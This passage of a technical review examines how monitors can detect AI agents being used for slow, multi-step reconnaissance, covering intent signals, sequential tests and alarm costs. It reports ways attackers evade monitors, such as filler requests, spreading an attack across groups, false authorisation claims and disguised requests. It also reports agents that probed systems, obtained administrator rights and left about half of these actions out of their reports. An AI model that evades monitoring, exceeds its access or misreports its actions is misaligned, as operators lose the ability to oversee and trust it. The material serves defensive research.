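The researchers hid attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. With 10 times as many, the system caught 81% to 87% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false-positive rate. With 100 times as many, the system caught 65.8% and the ordinary monitor 55%, both at a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues add that the system's advantage narrows when harmless traffic is very large, as it is for a big AI provider but not for most companies' help desks.

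Six people who fully understood how the system worked then spent two months attacking it. They found that renaming files or rewording a task could spread an attack over several groups and delay its detection. The team responded by comparing each request with several related groups instead of one.

Reconnaissance could be hard to group in this way, because questions about a log file and a network address have little in common except the service they concern. An operator of a help-desk agent could link requests by the name of that service and add up what all accounts have learned about it. The drawback is that many engineers ask about the same service at once during an outage. Pooling also led to many wrongful refusals in Sun and colleagues' test, so a pooled record is better used to choose what a person should review than to refuse anything automatically.

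### Unlisted attacks and agents with memory

An inventory can only contain items that someone thought to list. Isak and Dressman compare this to signature-based detection, which antivirus software uses to recognise known malicious files. It is precise and easy to explain, but it misses attacks whose components nobody has written down. The operator of a help-desk agent can start from an existing list of what the agent can reveal, but still needs to add an entry whenever a new tool lets the agent disclose something else.

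Magnet's tests assumed that each session starts afresh, which is no longer true of an agent that saves notes to memory. An agent that stores a host name on Monday can repeat it on Friday without a tool call, so a monitor that counts disclosures only from tool calls would miss the second disclosure. Isak and Dressman point out that memory could also help defenders, since it gathers evidence from many sessions in one place. But the monitor shouldn't use the agent's memory as its own record, because users can sometimes write to that memory, as one attacker in the Cisco Talos logs did.

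### The privacy cost of linked records

Linked records show what each person asked, when and from where, and most of these people have done nothing wrong. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor is a form of surveillance and that its mistakes interrupt people or send their conversations to a reviewer. Better linking increases this surveillance, because linking by device or payment method means collecting personal data that the agent doesn't otherwise need, and the stronger identity checks that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest would apply to every user.

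The records are also valuable to an attacker. A complete log of the help-desk agent's answers contains every fact it has disclosed to anyone, so an intruder who could read the log wouldn't need to ask the agent anything. A window or a buffer exposes less, but still stores real messages. The inventory exposes the least, because it records that a user learned the service account's name, but not the name itself.

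Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that companies could watch for patterns in DeepContext's running state instead of storing and reviewing large amounts of text. Reviewers would see less, but the numbers in that state would still belong to an identifiable account, and nobody could check an alarm from them alone. With an inventory, an operator could delete the full text after a few weeks and keep the six digits for longer. A reviewer alerted to a slow attack would then know which facts the user had obtained and, if the monitor had saved the dates, when. The reviewer might no longer be able to read the earliest conversations.

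## Judging a user's purpose from context

An inventory of 111111 shows that someone has obtained all six facts about a service, but not why they wanted them. Intent estimation means inferring that purpose from the available evidence. A monitor or a human reviewer can use five kinds of evidence, each of which makes some honest people look suspicious.

| Evidence | Where it comes from | How an attacker can fake it | Honest users it misjudges |
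|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose and authority | The user's own words, or a check outside the conversation | By typing a sentence, or by stealing a verified account | People whose real reason sounds like a cover story |
| Fit with the assigned task | Tickets, on-call rotas, job roles | By waiting for a real outage or opening a ticket | People who help a colleague or start work before a ticket exists |
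| Direction of the series | The order of requests and tool calls | By changing the order | Anyone who narrows down a fault or rewords a refused request |
| Account history | Earlier sessions, logins and devices | By taking over an established account | New staff and people who have changed jobs |
| What the agent has produced | Answers and tool results | With difficulty, because the attacker needs the facts | Anyone whose job needs the same facts |

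### Stated purpose and authority

A user's explanation is easy to obtain and has a large effect on what models do. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) took 398 queries that look harmful but have an innocent purpose, and listed the harmless information each user needed. The 14 models they tested supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of this information when given only the query, and between 25.1% and 72.1% when the same message also stated the purpose. Explaining a request therefore helps honest users a lot, but a dishonest user can give the same explanation.

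Monitors are also susceptible to unsupported claims. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) asked nine open models to approve or refuse harmful requests and unsafe agent actions, with and without a claim that someone had authorised them. The claim raised every model's approval rate, and the average rose from 15.6% to 29.8% for the harmful requests and from 53% to 73.5% for the unsafe actions.

Claiming authorisation can make models more likely to refuse honest users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* reports data from a student competition in which the students' claims of authorisation were true. Models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. Removing the mention from the requests that had it lowered their refusal rate to 13.7%. Models refused half of the requests that both mentioned authorisation and used security keywords, the highest rate. The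 models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of stated intent by writing innocent, ambiguous and malicious versions of each of 115 tasks. Every model gave safe answers to all three versions of a task less often than its average safety score would suggest. Models were less consistent on explanation and troubleshooting than on requests for plans and procedures. This is a problem for a help-desk agent, which mostly explains and troubleshoots.

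In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), models rejected a user's unsupported claim to be their developer. The hosted models replied that they had no employee records, credentials or identity service to check it against. A company has these, so its help-desk software can look up who has logged in and what that person's role allows, then give the model the result. The model then doesn't have to decide whether the user sounds convincing.

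That result can get lost when one model summarises a conversation for another. Hu gave monitors a note saying that an action was authorised, with or without a label marking the claim as unverified. Removing the label raised approval of risky actions from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B. The label can disappear without an attacker's involvement. When Hu had five ordinary models shorten such notes for storage in memory, they dropped the label's meaning from 36–90% of the notes, depending on the model.

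In a test of a complete chain of models, three monitors approved almost no risky actions while the label was intact, but they also rejected 47% to 100% of the safe ones. After the claim had been summarised and stored, they rejected no safe actions and approved 57% to 81% of the risky ones. Instructing monitors to distrust unverified claims didn't reliably help, since some remained vulnerable and others refused legitimate requests. Hu recommends storing the verification status as separate data attached to the claim. For the help-desk agent, this could be a field that only the login system can set and that summarising can't change.

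### Checking authority outside the conversation

AI providers have started to make similar checks. In describing the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says that whether high-risk security work, such as breaking into a system to test it, is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. It planned to block such work until it had better ways to limit access to known good users.

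Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, now gives approved users more freedom on its newer models. Individuals must show government photo identification, and organisations must give their business registration details. A company's in-house attack testers must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently and says a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. Approved users may still have legitimate work blocked, and no level of access permits a request with a stated malicious purpose.

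Passing these checks is much harder than typing a cover story. But approval only establishes who holds an account and what kind of work they do, and an approved user can still misuse it. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates described earlier claimed to have earned genuine bug bounties from companies they had extorted. Someone who steals an approved account would also gain its access. The programme reduces that risk by requiring organisations to use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days.

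The programme would do little about the six help-desk questions, because Anthropic classes network administration and log analysis as benign, and scanning publicly accessible systems as low-risk. The provider therefore has no particular reason to ask about the user's authority, so an operator worried about this kind of reconnaissance has to check it.

### Fit, direction and history

A company can judge whether a request fits the user's stated purpose better than an AI provider can, because it has records that the user didn't write. Its monitoring system shows whether a service has failed, and its on-call rota shows who should be fixing it. An attacker can wait for a real failure or open a false ticket, but either takes more effort than claiming to be on call. The company will mainly misjudge people who act before the records are updated, as good engineers often do.

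The direction of a series of requests is harder to interpret. *TRACE* (2026) instructs a model to judge a whole conversation. Before scoring anything, the model must make the strongest case for an innocent reading and for a hostile one. It then rates the innocent reading from 1 to 10. It checks whether a reasonable person with the stated purpose would ask these questions in this order, and whether the follow-ups narrow towards risky details. Arguing both sides should make the model less likely to keep its first interpretation. But someone diagnosing a fault also goes from general to specific, and an attacker who knows what they want can ask in any order.

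A move from reading to acting is more informative than reading alone. Among the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, stealing stored credentials and logging in to other machines were three to five times as common among the highest-risk users as among all users. Engineers also act after reading, but normally on the service that has failed. If someone asks about a payment service and then tries to log in to an unrelated database, the change of target is more suspicious than the move from reading to acting.

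Users sometimes reword a request to get around a refusal, but Zheng, Morgan and colleagues treat rewording and pushing back as ordinary responses to being misunderstood. Simulated users who did these things without explaining their purpose ended up with 4.6 to 19.9 percentage points more of the information they needed than the first answer had given them. Uppaal and colleagues also found that small changes in wording could change whether a model's answer was safe, so honest users have learned that trying again can help. A change of story is probably a better warning sign than a change of wording, because an honest user usually has only one reason for asking, whereas the attacker in the Mexican case kept inventing new scenarios.

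Account history can show whether today's requests are normal for this person, but it is less useful for identifying attackers by their technical skill. In Guru and colleagues' study, technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and using the chat interface, the API or a coding tool made no significant difference. An employee's sudden interest in unfamiliar systems is therefore worth more attention than expert knowledge of the systems they normally work with.

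Judging users by their history can also prolong a mistake. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, it redirected suspicious security traffic to a less capable model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, affected users could regain access by verifying their identity, but this might not suit everyone, so the company planned to apply most checks to individual requests instead of accounts. That would spare honest users the lasting effects of one bad judgement, but it would also discard the history that a monitor needs to detect slow reconnaissance.

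### Requests that look the same whatever the purpose

A monitor that judges intent from wording alone can miss disguised harmful requests. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as filters. Each model rated how harmless a request seemed, from 0 to 4, and blocked anything below 2. Across eight known ways of disguising a harmful request, the average share that got through ranged from 0.2% to 75%. Disguises with obvious signs of an attack usually failed, while those that resembled everyday questions got through about half the time or more.

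A new attack that the researchers designed to resemble ordinary requests got through even more often, with average pass rates of 96% and 87% for its two versions. Giving the filter the attack's characteristics made it much more effective. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the filter, the pass rate for one version fell from 53% to 8%. Xu and colleagues didn't measure how many honest requests this filter would block, so it may have blocked more of those too.

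The researchers acknowledge that identical text can't reveal a difference in purpose, and they didn't test whether earlier requests or other context would help. All their attacks sought harmful content, so a filter could at least look for traces of a harmful subject. A question about which version of a program a company runs may contain no such trace.

People don't agree on the right decision either. Xu and colleagues asked 95 people whether a model should answer seven everyday questions that could have a good or bad purpose. In one, someone who had read about a hacked website asked how the hackers got in. About 23% leaned towards having the model answer, 35% towards having it refuse, and 42% were neutral or unsure. Two-thirds of the respondents said that a model had refused a request of theirs that they considered legitimate. A monitor trained on judgements this inconsistent will make inconsistent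 decisions too.

### The same six questions from two people

Suppose a payment service fails at two in the morning. The on-call engineer tells the help-desk agent that the service is down and asks the six questions. On another night, when the service is working, an outsider who has stolen the engineer's password tells the agent the same thing and asks the same questions in the same order.

| Evidence | Engineer during the outage | Outsider on a quiet night | Separates them? |
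|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | On call, service down | On call, service down | No |
| Order of the questions | General to specific | General to specific | No |
| Facts obtained | 111111 | 111111 | No |
| History of past questions | The engineer's | The engineer's | No |
| Fit with the task | Service failing, incident open | Service healthy, no incident | Yes |
| Device | The engineer's usual laptop | An unfamiliar machine | Usually |
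| What happens next | Repairs the service | Tries to reach another machine | Yes, but after the agent has answered |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much each row is worth:

odds of an attack after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if hostile) / P(evidence if honest)

If both people would ask the same questions, the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same.

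The rows that differ do change the odds. Suppose that one in every 1,000 sessions like this is hostile, and that 90% of hostile sessions have no matching incident, compared with 10% of honest ones. The absence of an incident then multiplies the odds of an attack by 9 and raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.9%. If an unfamiliar device appears in 90% of hostile sessions and 5% of honest ones, it multiplies the odds by another 18. With both signs, assuming they are independent, the probability is about 14%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a monitor can have good evidence against someone who is still probably honest.

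A more patient outsider would wait for a real outage. The incident would then match their story, so mainly the device would reveal them, and the probability in this example would be below 2%. But the real engineer would probably be using the agent at the same time, and two simultaneous sessions from one account, on different machines and about the same failure, would be hard to explain. An outsider using their own account, such as a supplier's, would be easier to spot because neither the rota nor the role would match.

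### Intent against capability

Isak and Dressman, who designed the Magnet inventory, argue that a detector shouldn't depend on intent. They call intent "a property of the prompt", which an attacker can change by claiming to be a student with a class project. If a detector relies on intent, the attacker has only one obstacle to get past, and only once. They would instead base detection on what the agent has produced, which is harder to disguise. They would still track intent, but separately, so that each organisation can decide how much weight to give it.

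The two-person example is difficult for their approach because the engineer and the outsider have the same inventory, so a detector that looks only at capability must flag both or neither. Magnet's published results don't show how often real professionals would be flagged. Its precision works out at about 95%, but its harmless test cases were chatbot conversations and failed attacks. These are a poor substitute for a month of work by an engineer or a security tester, whose job requires collecting sensitive facts.

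Capability tracking can also miss hostile users. If someone spends an afternoon trying to extract a secret and fails, their inventory stays empty, even though their persistence is good evidence of their purpose. An inventory also omits facts learned elsewhere, such as a version number on a public login page.

But when intent estimation relies on the user's words, it fails as Isak and Dressman predict. A claim of authorisation made Hu's monitors more permissive, and real attackers have used false claims successfully. Isak and Dressman's objection is much weaker against evidence from outside the conversation. An attacker can't create an outage record or change the rota by rewording a prompt, so this evidence is part of intent estimation but not a property of the prompt.

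For a company's own agent, the two approaches work better in sequence than as alternatives. The inventory can identify the few users whose collected facts deserve attention, and a reviewer can then use outside records to check whether those users had a reason to collect them. The reviewer can also check a user's stated purpose against these records. If a user claims to be on call but the rota doesn't list them, the claim is evidence against them, provided the reviewer has first confirmed that the rota is up to date.

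When an attacker uses an agent to scout a third party, the AI provider rarely has access to the target's tickets or rotas, so it has to rely more on the user's verified identity, where the series of requests is heading and what the agent has produced. This strengthens the case for capability tracking, but it also increases the concern about wrongly flagging honest professionals, since security testers routinely work on their clients' systems.

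### Combining the evidence in a score

Anthropic's risk score for banned accounts, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), combines different kinds of evidence. Guru and colleagues calculate it by adding scores for the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. The evidence comes from Anthropic's safety classifiers and from public and internal intelligence about attackers.

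A traditional formula for cyber risk multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks any of the three should fail. But if a monitor multiplied its evidence this way, one missing factor would reduce the score to zero. Guru and colleagues give two cases where that would be a mistake. In one, an inexperienced user accidentally creates a working attack tool without any hostile purpose. In the other, a user with an explicit malicious purpose builds working malware, but nobody has found a victim.

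The effect is easy to see with invented scores from 0 to 10 for each part:

| Case | Threat profile | Model's contribution | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental attack tool | 0 | 9 | 7 | 16 | 0 |
| Malware with no known victim | 9 | 8 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Moderate concern throughout | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 |

The sum ranks the first two cases highest, while the product ranks them lowest. Addition also limits what an attacker can gain from a good cover story. If the story reduces the threat profile to zero, multiplying would make the whole score zero, but the sum would still include the model's contribution and the impact.

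The disadvantage is that honest people can score well above zero. The on-call engineer, for example, has no hostile purpose but has learned a lot from the agent about an important service. Guru and colleagues also say the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so it is better suited to deciding which cases to examine first.

Isak and Dressman object to combining intent and capability in a single score, because an organisation then can't adjust the two separately. An operator can avoid most of this problem by storing both scores alongside the total. A reviewer could then see whether a score of 16 came from a suspicious person with little information or from a trusted person with a lot.

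### When the agent explores without being asked

All this assumes that the agent's actions reflect what the user wants, but agents sometimes start looking around without being asked. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks, such as summarising a file, with no attacker involved. They arranged for each task to run into an ordinary problem: a missing file, a web page error or a lack of permission.

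In 1,297 of 2,000 runs, or 65%, the agent responded with at least one action that the researchers rated medium or high in severity. These actions included searching unrelated parts of the file system, probing websites for hidden pages, getting around access controls and emailing strangers. In one run, an agent that couldn't read a file searched the machine, found a log showing that it could obtain administrator rights, and used them to print the system's settings. The output contained the secret value it had been looking for, along with the researchers' API key.

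A monitor that saw only the tool calls could easily mistake this for reconnaissance by the user, which is roughly what happened during the researchers' preparations. An agent failed to find a text file on an academic's website, so it tried variations of the address, found the academic's code repositories and read every text file in them. One file contained a published set of AI safety test questions, including requests for help with a biological weapon. OpenAI flagged and blocked the account, and university administrators and campus security eventually became involved.

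The user may not be able to clear up the misunderstanding, because agents mentioned only about half of these actions in their final reports. If a reviewer asks about a network scan, an honest user might not know that it happened.

The problem could grow as models improve. Across four OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, both local and web reconnaissance increased with each more capable model. Jha and colleagues tested other companies' models less thoroughly, so the trend may not hold for them. The software around the model also affects how often reconnaissance occurs. When a web page was missing, GPT-5 carried out serious web reconnaissance in 83 of 120 runs with one agent system and in none with another.

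Errors can help distinguish some of these cases. The 406 successful runs without a simulated error included only one action of medium severity and none of high severity. A monitor should therefore note whether exploration began with a user's request or immediately after a failed tool call. If the help-desk agent searches six directories because a log file is missing, that search is little evidence of the purpose of the engineer who asked for the log.

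However, an error doesn't prove that the user is innocent. An attacker could ask for something that doesn't exist to get the agent to explore. Whatever started the search, the user may now have the results, so the inventory should include every fact that reached them and note which ones they asked for and which the agent found by itself.

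## Setting the alarm threshold and testing it

A monitor that combines several kinds of evidence still needs a threshold for raising an alarm. If the threshold is too low, reviewers waste time investigating honest engineers, and if it is too high, an intruder can collect all six facts before anyone looks. Attacks are also rare, so even a monitor that makes few mistakes can produce alarms that are nearly all false.

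### Adding up the evidence

In the example of the engineer and the outsider, each piece of evidence multiplied the odds of an attack by a fraction, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. When the requests in a series are independent, their ratios multiply:

*L* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed a test that can stop as soon as it has enough evidence. A monitor using it would update *L* after every request and compare it with two limits:

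upper limit = (1 − β) / α

lower limit = β / (1 − α)

Here α is the false-positive rate the operator will accept, and β is the share of attacks the operator is willing to miss. If *L* reaches the upper limit, the monitor raises an alarm. If *L* falls to the lower limit, the monitor treats the user as honest. While *L* is between the limits, the monitor waits for the next request.

With α = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the upper limit is 900 and the lower limit is about 0.1. An attacker is at least 900 times as likely as an honest user to produce any given series that triggers an alarm. Summing over all such series gives the same minimum ratio for the total probability of triggering an alarm. The attacker's probability can't exceed 1, so the honest user's can't exceed 1/900, which is close to the 0.001 the operator asked for.

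Suppose each request is twice as likely to come from an attacker, and one session in 10,000 is hostile:

| Requests so far | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 6 | 64 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 45% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 62% |

The ratio passes 900 at the tenth request, when the chance of an attack is still only about 9%. That chance passes 50% at the fourteenth. Wald's limits control how often the monitor is wrong about each kind of user, but they don't depend on how many users of each kind there are. The odds against an attack start at 9,999 to 1, so an operator who wants an attack to be more likely than not when the alarm goes off needs an upper limit of 9,999. An operator who would accept four false alarms for every real one could divide that limit by four, and the ratio would pass it at the twelfth request.

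The help-desk intruder needs only six questions, which bring the ratio to 64, so the questions alone would never trigger an alarm at either of these limits. Evidence from outside the conversation can make up the difference. In the earlier example, the lack of a matching incident multiplied the odds by 9 and an unfamiliar device multiplied them by 18. Together, these two checks raise the ratio more than seven further questions would, taking it from 64 to 10,368, just past 9,999.

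### What worked against network scans

Network defenders have used this test for two decades. In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) applied it to port scans, in which an attacker looks for vulnerable servers by trying to connect to many addresses. Scanners don't know which addresses are in use, so most of their attempts fail, while ordinary visitors usually get through. The researchers assumed that 80% of an ordinary visitor's attempts succeed, compared with 20% of a scanner's, so each failure multiplies the ratio by 4 and each success divides it by 4.

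They aimed for a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 99%, which gives an upper limit of 99 (β/α in their paper, where β is the detection rate). Three failures in a row give a ratio of 64, and four give 256, so the test needs at least four attempts to reach a verdict.

Jung and colleagues replayed a day of traffic from each of two research laboratories and compared their test with two existing detectors. As the laboratories had set it up, Bro flagged anyone who had tried 20 different addresses, and for common services it counted only failed attempts. Snort flagged anyone who contacted five addresses within 60 seconds. At the larger laboratory, the results were:

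| Detector | Known scanners flagged (of 121) | Suspected scanners flagged (of 692) | Benign visitors flagged (of 2,811) | Average addresses a known scanner reached first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential test | 121 | 659 | 30 | 4.0 |
| Bro | 121 | 0 | 0 | 21.4 |
| Snort | 63 | 28 | 57 | 16.8 |

The most convincing result is the speed of the sequential test, which caught every known scanner after about a fifth as many addresses as Bro needed. The recall figures are weaker evidence. The list of known scanners came from Bro, so Bro could not have missed any. The suspected scanners were visitors whose connections had failed at 80% or more of the addresses they tried, and the sequential test measures the same property. Jung and colleagues admit that this part of their argument is nearly circular.

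Scanners were also common in this comparison, at 22% of visitors, which is why 96% of the sequential test's alarms were correct even though it flagged about 1% of benign visitors. If only one visitor in 10,000 had been a scanner, fewer than 1% of its alarms would have been correct at the same error rates.

A network scan is easier to detect than reconnaissance through an agent, because a scanner's wrong guesses fail visibly, whereas an agent usually answers. The closest equivalent to a failed guess is probably a question about a host, account or file that doesn't exist, which suggests that the asker is guessing. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, point out that many networks now add and remove hosts and services all the time. An honest user may therefore also ask for something that has gone, which makes this evidence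 weaker than it used to be. Jha and colleagues found that agents, too, make wrong guesses after errors.

### Preventing attackers from building up credit

An attacker who understands the sequential test can defeat it. Jung and colleagues describe a scanner that mixes its attempts with connections to servers it knows are working. If successes and failures alternate exactly, the ratio goes up and down and never reaches either limit.

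The lower limit creates another weakness. In the tests, the detector stopped checking a visitor once it reached a verdict, so a scanner could have made four successful connections to be cleared and then scanned freely. A help-desk agent's monitor shouldn't clear anyone permanently, because someone can steal an account after months of honest use.

A method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, replaces the lower limit with a floor. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, use it to detect jailbreaks that develop over several turns of a chat. Their monitor gives each turn a risk score, converts it to the logarithm of the odds, and updates a running total *G*:

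*G*(new) = max( 0, *G*(old) + evidence from this turn − average evidence in harmless conversations )

The monitor raises an alarm when *G* reaches a chosen limit. In an ordinary conversation, the last two terms roughly cancel and *G* stays near zero. Because *G* can't go below zero, asking a hundred harmless questions first doesn't offset suspicious ones asked later. But harmless questions placed between suspicious ones still lower *G*, so the floor at zero doesn't solve the problem of filler.

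CUSUM also keeps monitoring each user until it raises an alarm, so anyone monitored for long enough will eventually trigger a false alarm by chance. An operator who uses it should therefore measure false alarms per user per month instead of per session.

### Why related questions carry less evidence

The table of doubling ratios assumes that requests from a given kind of user are independent of each other, but questions about a failing service are related. An engineer who asks where the logs are will probably ask about the version next, because both questions are part of the same repair. After the first question, the second is less surprising from either kind of user, so it does less to distinguish them.

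The correct calculation uses the probability of each request given the ones before it:

*r*ᵢ = P(request *i*, given the earlier ones, if hostile) / P(request *i*, given the earlier ones, if honest)

In the extreme case, anyone who asks the first question goes on to ask all six. The first has a ratio of 2 and the other five have a ratio of 1, so the product is 2 instead of 64. In a milder case, suppose the first request has a ratio of 2 and each later one has a ratio of 1.2. The true combined ratio is about 10 after ten requests and doesn't pass 900 until the thirty-fifth.

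A monitor that wrongly assumed independence would still raise its alarm at the tenth request. With one hostile session in 10,000, the chance of an attack would then be about 0.1%, not 9%. The false-positive rate would also exceed the 0.1% the operator chose, and most of the extra false alarms would come during outages, when many engineers ask the same group of questions.

Jung and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with connection attempts. They expect that in practice each attempt will tend to have the same outcome as the one before it, which makes their test reach a limit sooner. To calculate the ratio properly, they would need the joint probability of the whole series, which is much harder to estimate.

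For a help-desk agent, a practical compromise is to score groups of facts instead of single questions. The monitor could add evidence once when a user completes a marked pair of facts, such as the software version and the service account, and add nothing for further questions about the same repair. The operator can use the agent's logs to estimate how often honest users complete each pair. Few operators have logs of real attacks, so they will usually have to estimate how often attackers complete each pair, the numerator of the fraction, from staged attacks.

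### Measuring when the alarm comes

Most tests of monitors ask only whether an alarm occurred. Pramod and colleagues also measured whether it came at the right time. Their benchmark contains about 6,200 traces, or step-by-step records of agents at work:

| Kind of trace | Number |
|---|---|
| Harmful task split into steps | 582 |
| Harmless task with several steps | 583 |
| Split harmful task with harmless requests mixed in | 582 |
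| Refusal twin (copy of an attack that ends when the agent refuses) | 1,644 |
| Run in which a tool result contains planted instructions | 2,828 |

The harmful tasks had three to thirteen steps, with a median of seven. One model, Google's Gemma 4, wrote nearly all the agents' messages in the split tasks and simulated the results of their tool calls.

Each attack has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. In one trace of 72 messages, the agent drafts a fraudulent email before the window opens. The window runs from message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email, to message 68, when it sends stolen financial data to the attacker. A detection counts only if the monitor's first alarm falls inside the window, so an alarm at the drafting stage is too early. For split tasks, the median window is 10 messages.

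The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. They allowed each one to flag at most 10% of harmless traces. These are four of the results with Gemma 4 as the monitor:

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Recall | First alarm in the window | AUC on planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current message; the agent's action | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 |
| The whole conversation; the overall intent | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 |
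| The whole conversation; the agent's action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 |
| Quotes that another model picks out; the agent's behaviour | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 |

The monitor that judged intent had the highest AUC and the worst timing of the four. Its timing was poor partly because it also scored the user's messages and often raised its alarm on the request just before the agent's first harmful commitment. When the researchers counted only its scores for the agent, the share of its alarms that fell in the window rose from 17% to 41%.

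It also failed almost completely on planted instructions. Every one of those traces contains the attacker's text, including the harmless ones in which the agent ignores it, so judging the conversation's content hardly separates harmful traces from harmless ones. An operator who wants one monitor for both problems would do better to have it judge the agent's actions but read the whole conversation. Detecting reconnaissance requires that context because reading a version number is harmless by itself.

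The recall and timing figures in the table come from different thresholds, each chosen to give the best result for that measure, but a real monitor has only one threshold. So Pramod and colleagues ran a second test, in which they set the threshold on a separate group of harmless traces and kept it fixed. The action-judging monitor's recall was 96%, but its first alarm fell in the window in only 21% of attacks and came too early in 74%. It also flagged 13% of harmless traces, more than the intended 10%. The threshold was based on only 58 harmless traces, so about six of them determined its value.

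Across 500 random choices of those traces, the same monitor averaged 26% in the window, and the one that worked from quotes averaged 36%. These lower figures are a better guide to what an operator would get. Switching the monitor to Alibaba's Qwen3.6 helped somewhat, and the best configuration reached 54% at its most favourable threshold.

### Whether an early alarm is an error

Late alarms were rare in these tests, so the timing scores are low almost entirely because of early ones. The researchers examined 21 early alarms by hand. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a forged document, searching for a target's credentials or building a profile of someone from public pages. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and one was a plain mistake.

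The labelling rules deliberately excluded preparation. The model that labelled the traces was instructed not to count unsent drafts or reconnaissance of public sources as harm. The benchmark therefore penalises a monitor for flagging the kind of activity that a reconnaissance monitor is meant to detect. Pramod and colleagues accept that their timing score understates detection for this reason.

SafeDream, by Yan and colleagues, uses the opposite convention, in which an earlier alarm always scores higher. It measures detection lead, the number of turns between the alarm and the model's first harmful answer. On three sets of jailbreaks, its monitor raised the alarm an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before that answer, with false-positive rates of 6.6% to 8.0%. Filters that judged each turn separately raised the alarm, on average, after the model had complied.

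Both conventions have good arguments behind them. At the first message, the monitor would have almost no evidence, so its alarms would interrupt people who have done nothing wrong. But in reconnaissance, the attacker wants the information itself. Someone who learns six facts from a help-desk agent can use them later from another machine, so the agent may never commit to a harmful action and the harm window may never open. When detecting reconnaissance, the aim is therefore to raise an alarm during preparation, provided the monitor has enough evidence by then.

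An operator can use the inventory to define a more suitable window, which could open when an answer first completes a marked pair and close when the user has all the facts the attack needs. If someone asks the six help-desk questions in their original order, the third answer completes the pair of software version and service account, so the window runs from the third answer to the sixth. An alarm on the first question would still be too early, because almost everyone with a broken service asks it.

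Refusals raise a similar problem. Each refusal twin ends when the agent refuses. If the agent refuses after its first harmful commitment, the benchmark accepts an alarm raised between the two. If it refuses instead of making that commitment, any alarm counts as false. Monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of these twins with most models. Monitors that judged intent usually flagged more than 80%, and they typically rated the refusal message itself 8 or 9 out of 10 for suspicion. Mentioning possible fraud in a refusal seems to contribute to these high ratings.

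Alarms on requests the agent refuses waste reviewers' time if the monitor is meant to stop the agent, but those requests are useful evidence if it is meant to find people probing the agent. An operator has to decide which purpose the monitor serves before counting its mistakes, and may need a separate threshold for each purpose.

### What the alarms would cost

Suppose a provider's agent handles a million sessions, of which 100 are attacks. At the benchmark's recall of 94.3% and false-positive rate of 10%, the monitor would catch about 94 attacks and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Lowering the false-positive rate would help much more than catching the last six attacks:

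| False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision | Review time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94 | 99,990 | 0.09% | 8,340 hours |
| 1% | 94 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| 0.1% | 94 | 1,000 | 9% | 91 hours |
| 0.01% | 94 | 100 | 48% | 16 hours |

The lower rows are best cases, in which a stricter threshold misses no additional attacks. Some monitors can't achieve false-alarm rates that low. Pramod and colleagues tried a 2% limit on false alarms with three basic monitors on both split tasks and planted instructions, and five of the six combinations had no usable threshold. The monitors scored traces from 1 to 10, and more than 2% of harmless traces scored 10, so no threshold could separate them from attacks with the same score.

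The same arithmetic has limited intrusion detection for decades. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson believed the person responsible for handling the alarms would soon learn to ignore them, even if there were few enough to investigate.

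That makes precision important for a small operator too. If a company's help-desk agent handles 20,000 sessions a year and two are attacks, a false-positive rate of 10% means about eight false alarms every working day. One person could review them in 40 minutes. But after a year, that person would have seen about 2,000 false alarms and at most two real ones, and would probably have stopped reading them carefully.

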